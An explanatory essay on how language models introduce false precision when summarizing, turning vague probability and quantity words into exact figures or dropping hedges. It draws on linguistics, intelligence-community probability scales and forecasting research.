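# False precision when language models turn vague source language into exact figures

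## What a vague statement says and what an exact figure adds

A statement has false precision when it is more exact or more certain than the evidence supports. A standard example is a surveyor who paces out a field and records its length to the centimetre. Language models produce the same fault when they summarize documents, rewrite them or extract data from them. In these tasks, the evidence is the original document, or source.

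In an invented example, a company memo contains the sentence "Sales fell sharply in several regions and will probably recover next year." A manager asks a model for a one-line summary and gets "Sales fell 23% in five regions, with a 75% chance of recovery in 2027."

The summary is easier to put on a slide than the memo, but most of the details that make it so have no basis in the memo. "Sharply" means that the fall was large by the author's standard, which might be 6% for a grocery chain and 40% for a ski rental firm. Nothing in the memo points to 23% in particular. "Several" rules out one region and, for most readers, two, but four or seven would fit as well as five. "Probably" means only that recovery is more likely than not. A memo like this could also describe a 10% fall in one region and a 45% fall in another, a spread that a single figure of 23% hides.

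If the memo is dated 2026, a reader can work out that "next year" means 2027. This is a supported conversion, a change from words to a figure that the source justifies through arithmetic, a stated date or a published scale. A conversion is supported if a careful reader with only the source could arrive at that figure and no other. A memo that gives sales of 80 million last year and 60 million this year supports "down 25%". If a report's publisher officially ties "likely" to a range of percentages, the report supports that range but no single number within it. An undated memo doesn't support any year, and even in a memo dated 2026, "next year" may run into 2028 if the company's financial year starts in April.

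Models add unsupported precision in four main ways. They turn a probability word, such as "probably", into a percentage. They turn a vague quantity word, one for an amount or degree, into a number, as happened with "several" and "sharply". They drop a hedge, a word or phrase that weakens the writer's commitment to a claim, so "will probably recover" becomes "will recover". And sometimes they add a figure where the source had nothing to convert, as when the memo mentions trouble in the north and the summary reports twelve struggling stores.

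A dropped hedge is the easiest change to miss because it leaves no suspicious number. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real radiology report that said extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone was possibly due to chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, among other diagnoses. When the model Qwen3 (8B) paraphrased the sentence, it attributed the space to the disease without qualification. A clinician who relied on the paraphrase might start treating the wrong condition. This is called certainty inflation, where a rewrite presents a claim as more certain than the source does, and it is common enough that researchers have measured its rate.

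Hedges also take more forms than "may" and "possibly". Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, studied how well GPT-4's summaries of articles preserved the uncertainty in the originals, and they included conditions and verbs of belief among the expressions they tracked. One of their examples is "He believes that the Earth is flat." Removing "He believes that" turns a report of someone's opinion into a false claim about the Earth's shape.

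### Precision, accuracy, certainty and calibration

In everyday speech, people confuse precision, accuracy, expressed certainty and calibration. Precision is how finely a statement divides up the possibilities, so "23%" is more precise than "between 20% and 30%", whichever is true. Accuracy is closeness to the truth. If sales fell 24%, "between 20% and 30%" is accurate, while "31.6%" is precise but wrong. Expressed certainty is how sure a text sounds, whatever its writer believes. For example, "sales will recover" sounds surer than "sales may recover". Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true. A forecaster who says "75%" a hundred times is well calibrated if about 75 of those forecasts come true.

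Metrologists, who study measurement, use "precision" differently. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines accuracy as closeness to the true value (entry *2.13 measurement accuracy*) and precision as agreement between repeated measurements of the same thing (entry *2.15 measurement precision*). A bathroom scale that shows 71.3 kg every morning for someone who weighs 68 kg is precise in that sense. For a summary, the relevant sense is fineness, which the psychologists Yaniv and Foster call the graininess of a judgment in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*. They describe a trade-off in which a coarse estimate gives the listener less information but is more likely to be right. The memo's author chose a coarse description by writing "sharply", and the model made it finer without any new information.

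Calibration has a compact definition. Writing *p* for the stated confidence, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, require that

P(the answer is correct | stated confidence = *p*) = *p*.

Answers given with confidence 0.45 should be right 45% of the time. This standard applies to many statements taken together, so a single statement cannot meet or fail it. Whether sales recover or fall further in 2027, the result would not confirm or refute the summary's 75% figure.

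Suppose the full accounts come out and sales did fall 23%, in exactly five regions. Both figures in the summary were correct, but it still misreported the memo, whose author committed to neither. The model may have guessed well or taken the numbers from another text. Either way, a manager who tells the board "the memo puts the fall at 23%" is wrong about the memo. The author may have written "sharply" because the regional books were still open. A reader of the original could have asked about that, but a reader of the summary has no reason to, and a later unsupported figure that is wrong will look the same to them.

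Belem and colleagues build this separation into their measure. They let *c*(*x*) stand for the certainty that a text *x* expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and define the change in a rewrite as

δ = *c*(output) − *c*(source).

A positive δ means that the rewrite sounds more certain than the source. It doesn't measure whether the claim is true, so a rewrite that turns "may cause" into "causes" has a positive δ even if later trials establish the cause beyond doubt. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken memo will contain the mistake.

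Even a well-calibrated model can misreport a source by replacing vague language with an exact figure. Suppose a model's 75% forecasts come true three times in four, and it summarizes a memo that gives a looser estimate of the chance of recovery. The model's "75% chance of recovery" might be useful, and the summary would be accurate if it labelled the figure as the model's own estimate. Without that label, readers will take the figure for the opinion of the memo's author.

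### Why "50" can mean "about 50"

People often read an exact figure as approximate, although the discussion so far assumes they take it as exact. Linguists have learned a good deal about when this happens. Krifka's *Approximate Interpretations of Number Words* starts with a road sign near Zurich airport for a stop sign 103 metres ahead. Visitors find it ridiculous. A sign reading "100 metres" would pass without comment, because drivers would take it as roughly 100.

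Krifka's explanation assumes only one bias in speakers, a preference for simpler expressions where they will do. Suppose that a listener expects a whole number from 1 to 100, thinks each equally likely, and does not know whether the speaker is rounding. If she hears "thirty-eight", the speaker must mean exactly 38, because someone who meant "somewhere around 38" could just as well have said "forty", which is shorter. If she hears "forty", the speaker could mean it exactly or approximately. The approximate reading is more likely to be right, because it covers the values from about 36 to 44, whose combined probability Krifka puts at 0.08, while the exact reading covers a single value with probability 0.01.

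Whether a number counts as round depends on the scale as well as the length of the number word. Readers tend to take "forty-five minutes" more loosely than "forty minutes", because people divide hours into quarters.

A speaker with only a rough idea of a quantity would say 50, not 49.7. Saying 49.7 makes sense only for someone who can distinguish it from 49.6 and 49.8, so a listener infers that the figure came from a measurement or calculation precise enough to do that. A speaker who gives an exact figure therefore claims to know the quantity that precisely, in addition to claiming what it is.

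Lasersohn (1999), in *Pragmatic Halos*, analyses looseness differently. If Mary arrived fifteen seconds after three, "Mary arrived at three o'clock" is strictly false on this account, but close enough to the truth for most purposes. Lasersohn calls this leeway pragmatic slack. The literal value has a "halo" of other values that differ from it only in ways the conversation can ignore, and a word like "exactly" shrinks the halo. *On the Pragmatics of Pragmatic Slack* gives the example of a speaker who can blamelessly say that five hundred people came to a rally when 489 did. A fire marshal enforcing a limit of 495 would have less slack.

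Lasersohn distinguishes the loose use of exact expressions from true vagueness, and the distinction also applies to summaries. "Three o'clock" has an exact literal meaning that a listener can hold the speaker to, but "several" does not. A model that changes "about 50" to "50" removes leeway the writer explicitly included, while one that changes "several" to "five" adds a number the writer never gave.

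By this standard, the 23% is the worst of the three unsupported figures in the sales summary, since nobody rounds to 23 and a reader will assume that somebody calculated it. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as round, so a 65% chance often passes for an approximation. Readers may also take the 75% as approximate, though it is still much narrower than "probably". But hardly anyone would take "five regions" to mean four to six, because, as Krifka observes, counting keeps small numbers sharply distinct.

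Researchers disagree about whether people read even round numbers as approximate. Katzir and Ariel (2026), in *Don’t overthink! Round number expressions are interpreted sharp*, showed 236 people sentences such as "There are 30 marbles in the red bowl" and asked whether, according to the speaker, there were 27–33 marbles. Only about 10% of answers to the unmodified sentences were yes, against 6% when the speaker had said "exactly" and 86% with "about". Results were similar for round and non-round numbers. In a separate experiment, however, people found it more reasonable to say "30" of 33 objects than to say "32" of 35. People seem to know that speakers round, but still read the number as exact. These experiments tested counted objects without conversational context, and measured quantities such as distances may well allow more approximation. The dispute concerns only round numbers such as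 50, since both sides read 49.7 as exact. If Katzir and Ariel are right about counts, a model that drops the "about" from "about 50" changes the meaning more than Krifka's account would suggest.

Exactness also changes what people think of the speaker. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (Mühlenbernd, 2026) describes an experiment by Solt and colleagues in which 371 people rated speakers who gave a bicycle's price as "$500" or "about $500", or made similar remarks in other scenes. The speakers who left out "about" seemed more competent, knowledgeable and pedantic. The Association for Psychological Science report *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments by Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues in which people judged advisers more confident when their answers had more digits, and preferred a price tip of $63 to one of $60.

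Readers may give a precise number less weight when it comes from a machine. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, gave 112 people the shop price of a DVD drive and asked what the retailer had paid for it. When the price came from the retailer, people guessed $8.20 below a price of $30 but only $4.70 below a price of $29.75. The difference disappeared when a computer program appeared to have averaged the price from several shops. This finding may not extend to language models, because the program only fetched and averaged prices. A model's summary of a memo is written in prose and presents the figures as the memo author's, so readers will naturally assume that a person chose a figure such as 23%.

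Context can make people doubt that an exact figure is meant literally. In *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgments, 66 people read that Fred's new laptop had cost $51. They put only about 19% of their probability on $51 and spread the rest over prices such as $500 and $1,000, presumably because a $51 laptop is hard to believe. Gemini put 100% on $51 in every run, and GPT-5.2 about 80% on average. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) found that people leaned slightly towards exact readings of sharp numbers like 51, while the models leaned strongly towards exact readings of round ones. A model may therefore lose some of a source's vagueness when interpreting it, before writing anything.

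### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model on a huge collection of web pages, books and code, and adjust the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

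A model writes a summary by the same procedure. The memo comes first in the text and changes the probabilities of everything after it, usually for the better, but the model has no built-in step for checking each figure against the memo before writing it. If "sales fell" was often followed by a percentage in the pretraining text, a percentage is a likely continuation here too. These probabilities apply to words, so although a model might give the token "75" a probability of 0.4 at some point in the sentence, that 0.4 is not an estimate of the chance that sales will recover.

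Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text but does not yet answer requests well. Developers therefore train it further, usually starting with examples of good answers. Then people, or another model, compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers commonly train a second model to predict these choices and adjust the first model's weights until its answers score well. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, the reward can come directly from the check. In either case, training makes whatever earned the reward more likely. If raters prefer "75%" to "probably" and nobody compares the answer with the memo, training reinforces the exact figure.

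## What people understand by probability words

A model that replaces "probably" in its source with "75%" treats the word as if it meant an exact number. Intelligence agencies have tried for decades to assign numbers to such words, because their analysts write about uncertain matters and officials act on the wording. Psychologists have measured which numbers people associate with these words.

### Sherman Kent and the "serious possibility"

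In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. It concluded that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent belonged to the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA's) Board of National Estimates, which had worked on the text. In his essay *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he writes that a few days after the estimate appeared, a senior State Department official asked him what odds "serious possibility" stood for.

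Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had read the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. One meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell in between.

The board members who wrote the sentence had not agreed with each other either. The phrase was vague enough that members could approve it whether or not they expected an attack. A summary that turned it into a percentage could have matched at most one member's view, and it would have hidden that the board had no shared view.

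Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first gave eleven phrases eleven different odds, but dropped that scheme because their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions and readers would not have inferred them from the words. In their final version, "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12, and "chances about even" meant 50%, give or take about 10. "Probably not" meant 30%, give or take about 10, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. "Probable" therefore covered about 63% to 87%, while a 15% chance fell between two ranges and had no word.

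Kent assigned no odds to "possible" and wanted writers to save it for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose likelihood nobody could estimate. He admitted that people also use the word for a low probability, perhaps under 40%, 30% or 20%. Photo interpreters, who identified buildings and equipment in aerial pictures, wrote "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable", and "probable" for what he called "almost certain".

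The scheme never became official. Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. People still disagree about whether writers should replace probability words with numbers.

### Which words people agree on

Kent's ranges came from two people's judgment. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, David Wark surveyed people who used the words: 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers at the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts gave each of 41 expressions a probability from 0 to 100, in steps of 10, or marked that no number applied. The policy officers answered a shorter version. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70% of answers were within 10 points of the most common one.

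"Probably" passed, with 90% of analysts answering within 10 points of 75, the most common answer. "Likely", "good chance", "unlikely" and "almost certainly" also passed. "Possibly" failed, with only 53% of analysts near its most common answer of 50. Most hedging verbs also failed, including "might", "could", "believe", "suggests" and "indicates that", although "may" narrowly passed at 73%. Thirteen years after the Yugoslavia estimate, analysts' answers for "serious possibility" had two peaks and ranged from about 25 to 95.

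The form offered only multiples of ten, and when someone marked several neighbouring values, Wark recorded their average. The analysts counted as answering 75 for "probably" had presumably marked both 70 and 80. If so, the most common answer for the word was a range that Wark had reduced to its midpoint. The same procedure would have turned Kent's reading of "possible", anywhere from 10 to 90, into 50.

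Policy officers consistently gave lower numbers than analysts. For "highly likely", their most common answer was 80, compared with 90 among analysts. In the misunderstanding over Yugoslavia, officials had also read lower odds than Kent intended. Wark warned that he had run the survey informally and could not rule out that colleagues had conferred.

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected average readings of 52 expressions from 20 studies, mostly of students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly between studies, and Mosteller and Youtz thought this stability might make it possible to give the words standard meanings. They also proposed that adding "very" halves an expression's distance from the end of the scale. If "likely" means 72%, it is 28 points short of certainty, so "very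 likely" should be 14 points short, at 86%.

*Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review by Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), allows a rough check of the rule. In its pooled studies of laypeople, "likely" meant 72% and "very likely" meant 84%, close to the prediction. "Common" meant 59%, but "very common" meant 60% rather than the predicted 79% or so.

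People can disagree widely about what a probability word means even when the average answer is stable. In the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed, "rare" averaged 10%, but individual answers ranged from 0 to 80%. Answers for "common" ranged from 10% to 100%, so one patient could take "rare" to mean a higher probability than another takes "common" to mean.

### Why "possible" has no typical reader

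Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as the exception because it had distinctly different meanings for different people. In *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications* (1992), Spedden and Ryan asked 76 graduate students how likely a chemical was to cause cancer in humans if scientists had classified it as a "possible" or "probable" human carcinogen. The average answer for "possible" was 43%, but the most common was 50%, and only three of the 76 students gave a number from 31 to 49. Replacing "possible" with the average would therefore give a figure that almost none of them had in mind.

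Kent's two senses of "possible" may explain part of the split. A reader who takes it to mean "unlikely, but don't rule it out" will give a low number, while one who takes it to mean "nobody can say" may give 50. That 50 would express ignorance rather than a judgment that the chances are even. If a source says that a merger is possible and a summary gives it a 50% chance, the summary adds an estimate that isn't in the source.

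Spedden and Ryan's experiment also shows how easily a neighbouring word can change people's interpretation of a probability word. Students who rated "probable" first gave it an average of 60%, while those who had just rated "possible" gave it an average of 70%. People can also misread the carcinogen labels. Agencies use them to grade the evidence that a chemical can cause cancer at all, so "probable carcinogen" doesn't tell a person who has touched the chemical how likely they are to fall ill. Any percentage attached to that label has to describe how likely it is that the chemical can cause cancer.

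People agree less about the meaning of negative probability words than positive ones. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked for their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer might have meant. The standard deviation of the best estimates was about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely". They suggest that a positive phrase directs attention to reasons why something would happen, while a negative phrase suggests that it won't happen without naming what would happen instead. Another possible explanation they offer is that people get more practice with likely events, because they notice things that happen more than things that don't.

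Positive and negative phrases can also affect people differently even when they convey the same probability. Wintle and colleagues describe an experiment in which nearly three times as many people endorsed a medical treatment when it had "some possibility" of working as when its effectiveness was "quite uncertain". A separate group had given the two phrases the same probability. A model that replaced both phrases with the same percentage would preserve the probability but lose the encouragement in the first and the warning in the second.

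It is less clear how consistently each person interprets probability words. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, cites several earlier reviews that found that individuals are consistent in their own interpretations but differ from each other. It also cites studies in which the same person's interpretation changed with context, partly because people take into account how common they think an event is. According to Wintle and colleagues, weather forecasters who have learned to associate particular numbers with particular phrases vary as much as other people when the context changes.

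### A word as a curve

People accept many numbers for a probability word, some better than others, so a single average loses most of what they mean. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, instead described each word with a membership function, μ(*p*), which scores how well each probability *p* fits the word on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (definitely).

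The simplest way to build one is to ask a reader for a lowest, best and highest value and join them with straight lines, as Wintle and colleagues did. Suppose that reader A says that "likely" means at least 55%, ideally 70% and at most 90%. Then

μ(*p*) = (*p* − 55)/15 for *p* from 55 to 70,

μ(*p*) = (90 − *p*)/20 for *p* from 70 to 90,

and μ(*p*) = 0 everywhere else. Reader B answers 60%, 80% and 100%. Their scores for "likely", with the average in the last row, are:

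| Probability | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reader B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 |

Each of the two readers gives some percentage a perfect score of 1 for "likely", but their average score never reaches 1 and is flat from 70% to 80%. The scores measure how well a percentage fits the word, so they aren't probabilities and needn't add up to 1. Reader A's score of 0.50 at 80% means that 80% is a middling example of "likely", not that a writer who uses the word has an even chance of meaning 80%.

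Intelligence analysts differ widely on which probability best matches "likely". In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked Canadian intelligence analysts to score how well each of eleven probabilities, from 0 to 100%, could replace a phrase. The probability that each analyst scored highest for "likely" averaged 69% among the Canadians and 74% among a group of British analysts, with standard deviations of about 25 and 20 points.

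The curves can also define a range for each word, with the boundary between two neighbouring words where their curves cross. Ho and colleagues set ranges this way from the Canadian analysts' answers and tested them against the British analysts' answers. On average, 79% of the British answers fell within the new ranges, compared with 53% for the official US scale and 56% for the official British one. Both groups were small, with 34 Canadians and 27 Britons, but the size of the difference suggests that the official scales poorly described how even professionals used the words.

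### The official scales

In the United States, the current scale comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts who express a likelihood in words to use one of two sets of terms:

| Range | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
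| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive separates likelihood, the chance that something happens, from confidence, which describes the basis for that judgment, including the quality and quantity of the sources and the analysts' understanding of the topic. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but much less confident in a 50% estimate, based on one informant, that a government will fall. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level such as "high confidence" in the same sentence as a likelihood.

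Even with the rule in place, agencies define confidence differently and analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default, according to a 2019 paper from within the intelligence community that ODNI released in 2024. The paper also argues that likelihood and confidence are distinct but can't be fully independent. It would make no sense to write that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow and then report low confidence in that judgment. A model that turns "moderate confidence" in an intelligence report into "60% likely" treats a statement about the evidence as a statement about the event.

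Other institutions give the same words different ranges. Ho and colleagues list UK Defence Intelligence's scale as of 2015, and *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reproduces the scale NATO adopted in 2016. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its own scale, which also includes "about as likely as not". *Words or Numbers?* (2025), an experiment with the IPCC's vocabulary, gives that term a range of 33–66%. The table compares these scales with Kent's proposal and treats close variants, such as "very likely" and "highly likely", as the same term.

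| Term | Kent's proposal | US directive | UK Defence Intelligence | NATO | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 15–20% | 10–40% | under 33% |
| Even chance | 40–60% | 45–55% | no term | 40–60% | 33–66% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–70% | 60–90% | over 66% |
| Very likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | 75–85% | over 90% | over 90% |

The five ranges for "likely" overlap only between 66% and 70%. For "very likely", the British range ends at 85% and the IPCC's begins at 90%, so no probability satisfies both. The IPCC's categories are also nested, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely", whereas the US directive gives each term its own band.

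In 2015, the British scale used "realistic possibility" for 25–50% and had no term for an even chance. Adam Kucharski gives the UK's official meaning as 40–50% in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, so the range can depend on when a document was written. Kucharski ran an online quiz in which over 5,000 people put numbers on 19 phrases, and "realistic possibility" had the widest spread. The participants chose to take the quiz and don't represent the public, but the phrase often reaches the public through headlines about intelligence assessments.

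### Whether readers follow the scales

An institution can publish a scale that defines its probability words, but readers may never look at it. Wintle and colleagues tested four ways of presenting the US directive's probability words. One group saw only the words, a second could click on a link to the scale, a third could see the range by hovering over the word, and a fourth saw the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

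The researchers measured how far each person's range overlapped with the official one by dividing the shared part by the total span of both. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15% and the directive defines it as 5–20%, the ranges share 10 points of a 19-point span, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with brackets. Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked on it.

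Mandel and Irwin point out that this measure penalizes readers for being precise. If the official range is 40–60%, someone who answers 45–55% scores only 50% despite staying inside it. But brackets also improved a simpler measure, the share of best estimates that fell within the official range, from 59% with words alone to 82%.

Mandel and Irwin showed 1,202 people the NATO scale, in some cases without its numbers, and then showed them a forecast. Among those who had seen the full scale, about 40% gave a best estimate in the official range when the forecast used only "likely" or "unlikely". That rose to 69% when the forecast gave the range, with or without the word, so about three in ten still chose a number outside it.

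Many people who saw only the word seemed to have no number in mind for it. Nearly a quarter answered exactly 50, whether the forecast said "likely" or "unlikely", and about one in ten gave roughly 50 for the lowest, best and highest values. The forecast was about half of a group of civilians surviving, which may have suggested 50 to some people, but few people who saw a range gave that answer.

Ho and colleagues found that only 27% of British and 25% of Australian readers' best estimates matched the IPCC's scale, even though these readers had access to it. The European Commission's terms for drug side effects are even further from ordinary usage. On a drug label, "rare" officially means a risk between 0.01% and 0.1%, but laypeople in the studies that Andreadis and colleagues reviewed took it to mean about 10%, at least a hundred times higher.

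The order of word and number also affects how people interpret them. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, which advises European food safety experts, describes an experiment that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". People were more inclined to pick outcomes at or beyond the extreme end of the range when the word came first, whereas their answers fell fairly evenly on either side of the correct one when the number came first.

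### Converting a word into a number

In the sales memo, 75% is a reasonable guess at what "probably" conveys. It is the midpoint Kent chose and the most common answer among Wark's analysts. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews research suggesting that language models interpret such words broadly as people do. But the guess reflects how typical readers understand the word, and the memo's author might have meant 60%. The memo might also have several authors who, like the members of Kent's board, never compared their odds.

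Converting each hedge in a sentence to a number separately can produce a figure that no reader would choose. Kent noticed that writers often soften "it is likely" to "we believe it is likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each stand for 75%, multiplying them gives 56%, although the writer almost certainly just meant "likely".

Converting a word by an official scale requires knowing which scale the writer used. "Likely" can be converted to "55–80% on the directive's scale" in a US intelligence report and to "over 66%" in an IPCC report, but no scale applies in the sales memo. Keeping the original word can also mislead. If a British summary copies "likely" from a NATO report without explanation, a reader who knows the 2015 British scale will understand 55–70% where NATO meant 60–90%. The range a word stands for depends on who wrote it, who reads it and what it describes, and no single number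 within that range is its meaning.

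## Whether a number should replace the word

If "likely" means different things to different readers, writers could avoid the problem by giving a percentage. Many forecasting researchers recommend this, and intelligence officers have argued about it since Kent's dispute with the "poets". The researchers' advice is for people who report their own judgments, so it may not suit a model that reports someone else's.

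### What vague words cost

In 1961, President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officers, to evaluate a plan for Cuban exiles to invade at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Its author, Brigadier General David Gray, expected readers to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable. Gray was still troubled in 1977 that he hadn't insisted on figures.

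Percentages also let people check a forecaster's record. A common measure is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no forecast is

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. An average over hundreds of forecasts reveals a lot about a forecaster's skill. Nobody can score "likely" without first deciding what number the forecaster meant.

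Friedman and colleagues used this score to estimate how much accuracy forecasters lose when they use words. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

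The researchers sorted the volunteers' percentage forecasts into bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, as if the forecaster had used a word and the reader had converted it back to a number. Seven bands stood for a scale of probability words, three for low, moderate and high confidence, and two for verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that a claim is probably true. The table shows how much this worsened the average Brier score.

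| Forecasters | Seven bands (US directive) | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters were the top 2% of performers each year. Their losses look enormous partly because their scores were already close to zero. A 95% forecast that comes true scores 0.0025, but rounding to two bands changes it to 75%, which scores 0.0625, or 25 times worse. Extreme cases also raise the average. The superforecasters' median loss with two bands was smaller, but still large, at 142%. Barbara Mellers, one of the researchers, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that worries about false precision can be justified, but that coarse categories discard the beliefs of the most accurate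 forecasters.

In practice, misreading a probability word probably does more damage than the width of its official range. The directive's seven terms reduce accuracy by only 0.7% for forecasters as a whole, which seems a weak argument for numbers, but this calculation assumes that every reader converts each term to the midpoint of its range. Most of the people to whom Mandel and Irwin showed a word alone missed that range altogether.

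The results also don't show that forecasters can tell 73% from 75%. A deliberately cautious test found that the average superforecaster could usefully divide the scale into about 11 bands, each roughly nine points wide. About three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five.

### Words that leave room to exaggerate

Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to send probabilities as words but to receive them as numbers. One reason may be that words let a sender exaggerate without lying. *Numbers Tell, Words Sell* (Thaler, Toma and Wang, 2025) tested this with 500 pairs of people. The sender in each pair knew the chance of drawing a red ball from a box, and the receiver had to guess it from the sender's message. Senders wrote one message with a percentage and another with a word from a list, then chose which they would rather send.

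Senders chose the word only 14% of the time when they earned more for accurate guesses, but that share rose by 25 percentage points when they earned more for high guesses or for low ones. In a second experiment, academic researchers described the measured effects of real policies to policymakers, and an incentive to make the effects seem large raised the researchers' use of words by 29 percentage points. This experiment involved 145 researchers and 66 policymakers, according to *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, a summary from Warwick's Policymakers Lab.

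Thaler and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. A sender who knows that the chance is 57% and writes "66%" has lied, while one who writes "probable" can claim to have told the truth. When senders had an incentive to persuade, about three-quarters of the numbers they sent were exaggerated by no more than 3 points. Senders who preferred words exaggerated more when they used them, judging by the numbers participants attached to each word.

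Receivers guessed about 23 points higher when their sender wanted a high guess than when the sender wanted a low one. Even receivers who were told about the sender's incentive didn't discount the sender's message enough.

In both experiments, the sender knew the exact figure and could choose to withhold it, but many writers don't have one. The author of the sales memo may have written "sharply" to make the fall sound dramatic, or because the accounts were incomplete, and a model can't infer the reason from the word alone.

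### Percentages at the Defense Intelligence Agency

Opponents of numbers reply that a percentage can make a hunch look like a measurement. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asking what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In 2007, the US National Intelligence Council defended its use of words, saying that precise ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".

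The rounding study partly answers Lowenthal, since good forecasters could make distinctions of about that size. But it covered questions with clear outcomes, and the volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. It provides little evidence about judgments of where a country will be in ten years.

Some evidence also supports the worry that exact numbers encourage overconfidence. Among all forecasters, rounding near-certain forecasts into seven equal bands slightly improved the median score. The improvement was larger under a scoring rule that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The superforecasters showed no such benefit.

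The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried using percentages in the 1970s. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, traces the trial to complaints from Pentagon officials, especially Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, about phrases such as "it is believed". Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became the agency's director during the trial, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could do better too.

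From January 1976, the agency printed percentages such as 30% or 90% in selected reports to show the probability that a judgment was valid. It printed a letter beside each percentage to show the analyst's confidence in the source material, with A for high, B for medium and C for low. Readers could therefore tell when a 90% judgment rested on weak sources.

The agency then asked 750 readers what they thought, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages and said the figures increased their confidence in the agency's judgments and made briefings based on them more credible. Readers showed little enthusiasm for the letters. In July 1976, the agency extended the percentages to all major judgments in its Defense Intelligence Notices, one of its main report series, and dropped the letters.

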